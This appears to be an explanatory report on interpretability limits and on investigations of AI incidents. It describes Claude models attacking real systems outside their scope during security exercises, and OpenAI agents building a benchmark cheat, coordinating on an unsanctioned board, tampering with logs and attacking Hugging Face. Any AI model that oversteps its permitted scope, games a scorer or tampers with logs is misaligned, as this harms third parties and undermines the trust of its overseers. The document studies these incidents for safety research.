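Researchers may find where a model represents something and still be unable to change what the model does with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Descriptions of the activation at the line break suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered the model as they had in the odd-number task. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description never changed the rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located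 the planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may be spread over several tokens, or may matter most at another layer.

There is also a mathematical reason why the best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose an activation has two entries,

h = (s + n, n)

where s is the property of interest and n is something unrelated. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its direction is w = (1, −1). But raising s by one unit moves h along (1, 0). A researcher who steers along w also lowers n, which later layers may use for another purpose. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues cite work by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas on this gap between prediction and control. They conclude that failed steering doesn't make a feature useless for detection, although it weakens the claim that the feature causes the behaviour.

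### Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from that year in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Nobody had planted these failures for investigators to find. Each model had to find a secret on a target machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and an internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its target shut down. The fourth case, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, got only a preliminary assessment.

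Anthropic first reported in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this conclusion on the models' written reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

One experiment that cast doubt on the first account required only queries. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but explained it away in context.

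The investigators also edited the model's context and replayed transcripts from chosen points. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went out of bounds about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
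| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, 0% without it |
| Research model | Inserted "this is real" into its reasoning | Backed off in 100% of replays, against 5.5% with no edit |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, against 69% with no edit |
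| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by reading pages |

These are causal experiments on the text the model reads, and they produced the most useful findings in the assessment. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and it held back because of a sign that it lacked permission. Mythos 5 obeyed a reminder it had just read, but often stopped obeying it after a few turns of its own activity. The method is limited because each replay begins in the middle of an attack, so the model may partly be continuing what it finds, and because another model had to invent the tools' replies.

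The investigators used internals mainly to check whether the models believed what they wrote. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, they found 44 (19%) where descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. They also used a simpler tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, slightly more than the 8.2% in a matched control.

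Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, since nobody can look up a model's beliefs as they can look up its training data. Some descriptions also portrayed the model as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that this might just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for going on. The investigators say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, since researchers have more experience with them. This is a little surprising after the July mistake and the addition case. The replays seem more reliable because they do not depend on a model's account of itself.

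Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no definite answer. Mild forms of the same biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks did not obviously reward it. In one experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more exercises in respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the version with the extra exercises 2.8, and the released model 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected them of making the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The experiment suggests that the exercises reduce the bias,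 but it does not show what caused it.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that the agents developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. They then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

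About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated shared more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. This conclusion rests on what the agents wrote and did, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. With so many messages, investigators can reconstruct a sequence of events and a shared plan fairly well, but the motive is harder to establish. One test would be to rerun the agents with the scorer's code visible to them. If they wanted only to understand the scorer, they should have no reason to attack anyone.

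Anthropic ran a related experiment on its own models, using a simplified simulation of the attack. It made the exploits easy so that the result would depend more on whether a model would attack than on whether it could. Eight Claude models never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward attacked it in 38% of runs. This is causal evidence that such training can produce such an attack, but it does not show that OpenAI's agents acquired the tendency in the same way.

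METR has since called for independent investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Running the models would allow replays like Anthropic's, and analysing the data would allow searches like the one that found the mistranslated pairs. Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation of its own four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the attacks and to employees who may share confidential information.
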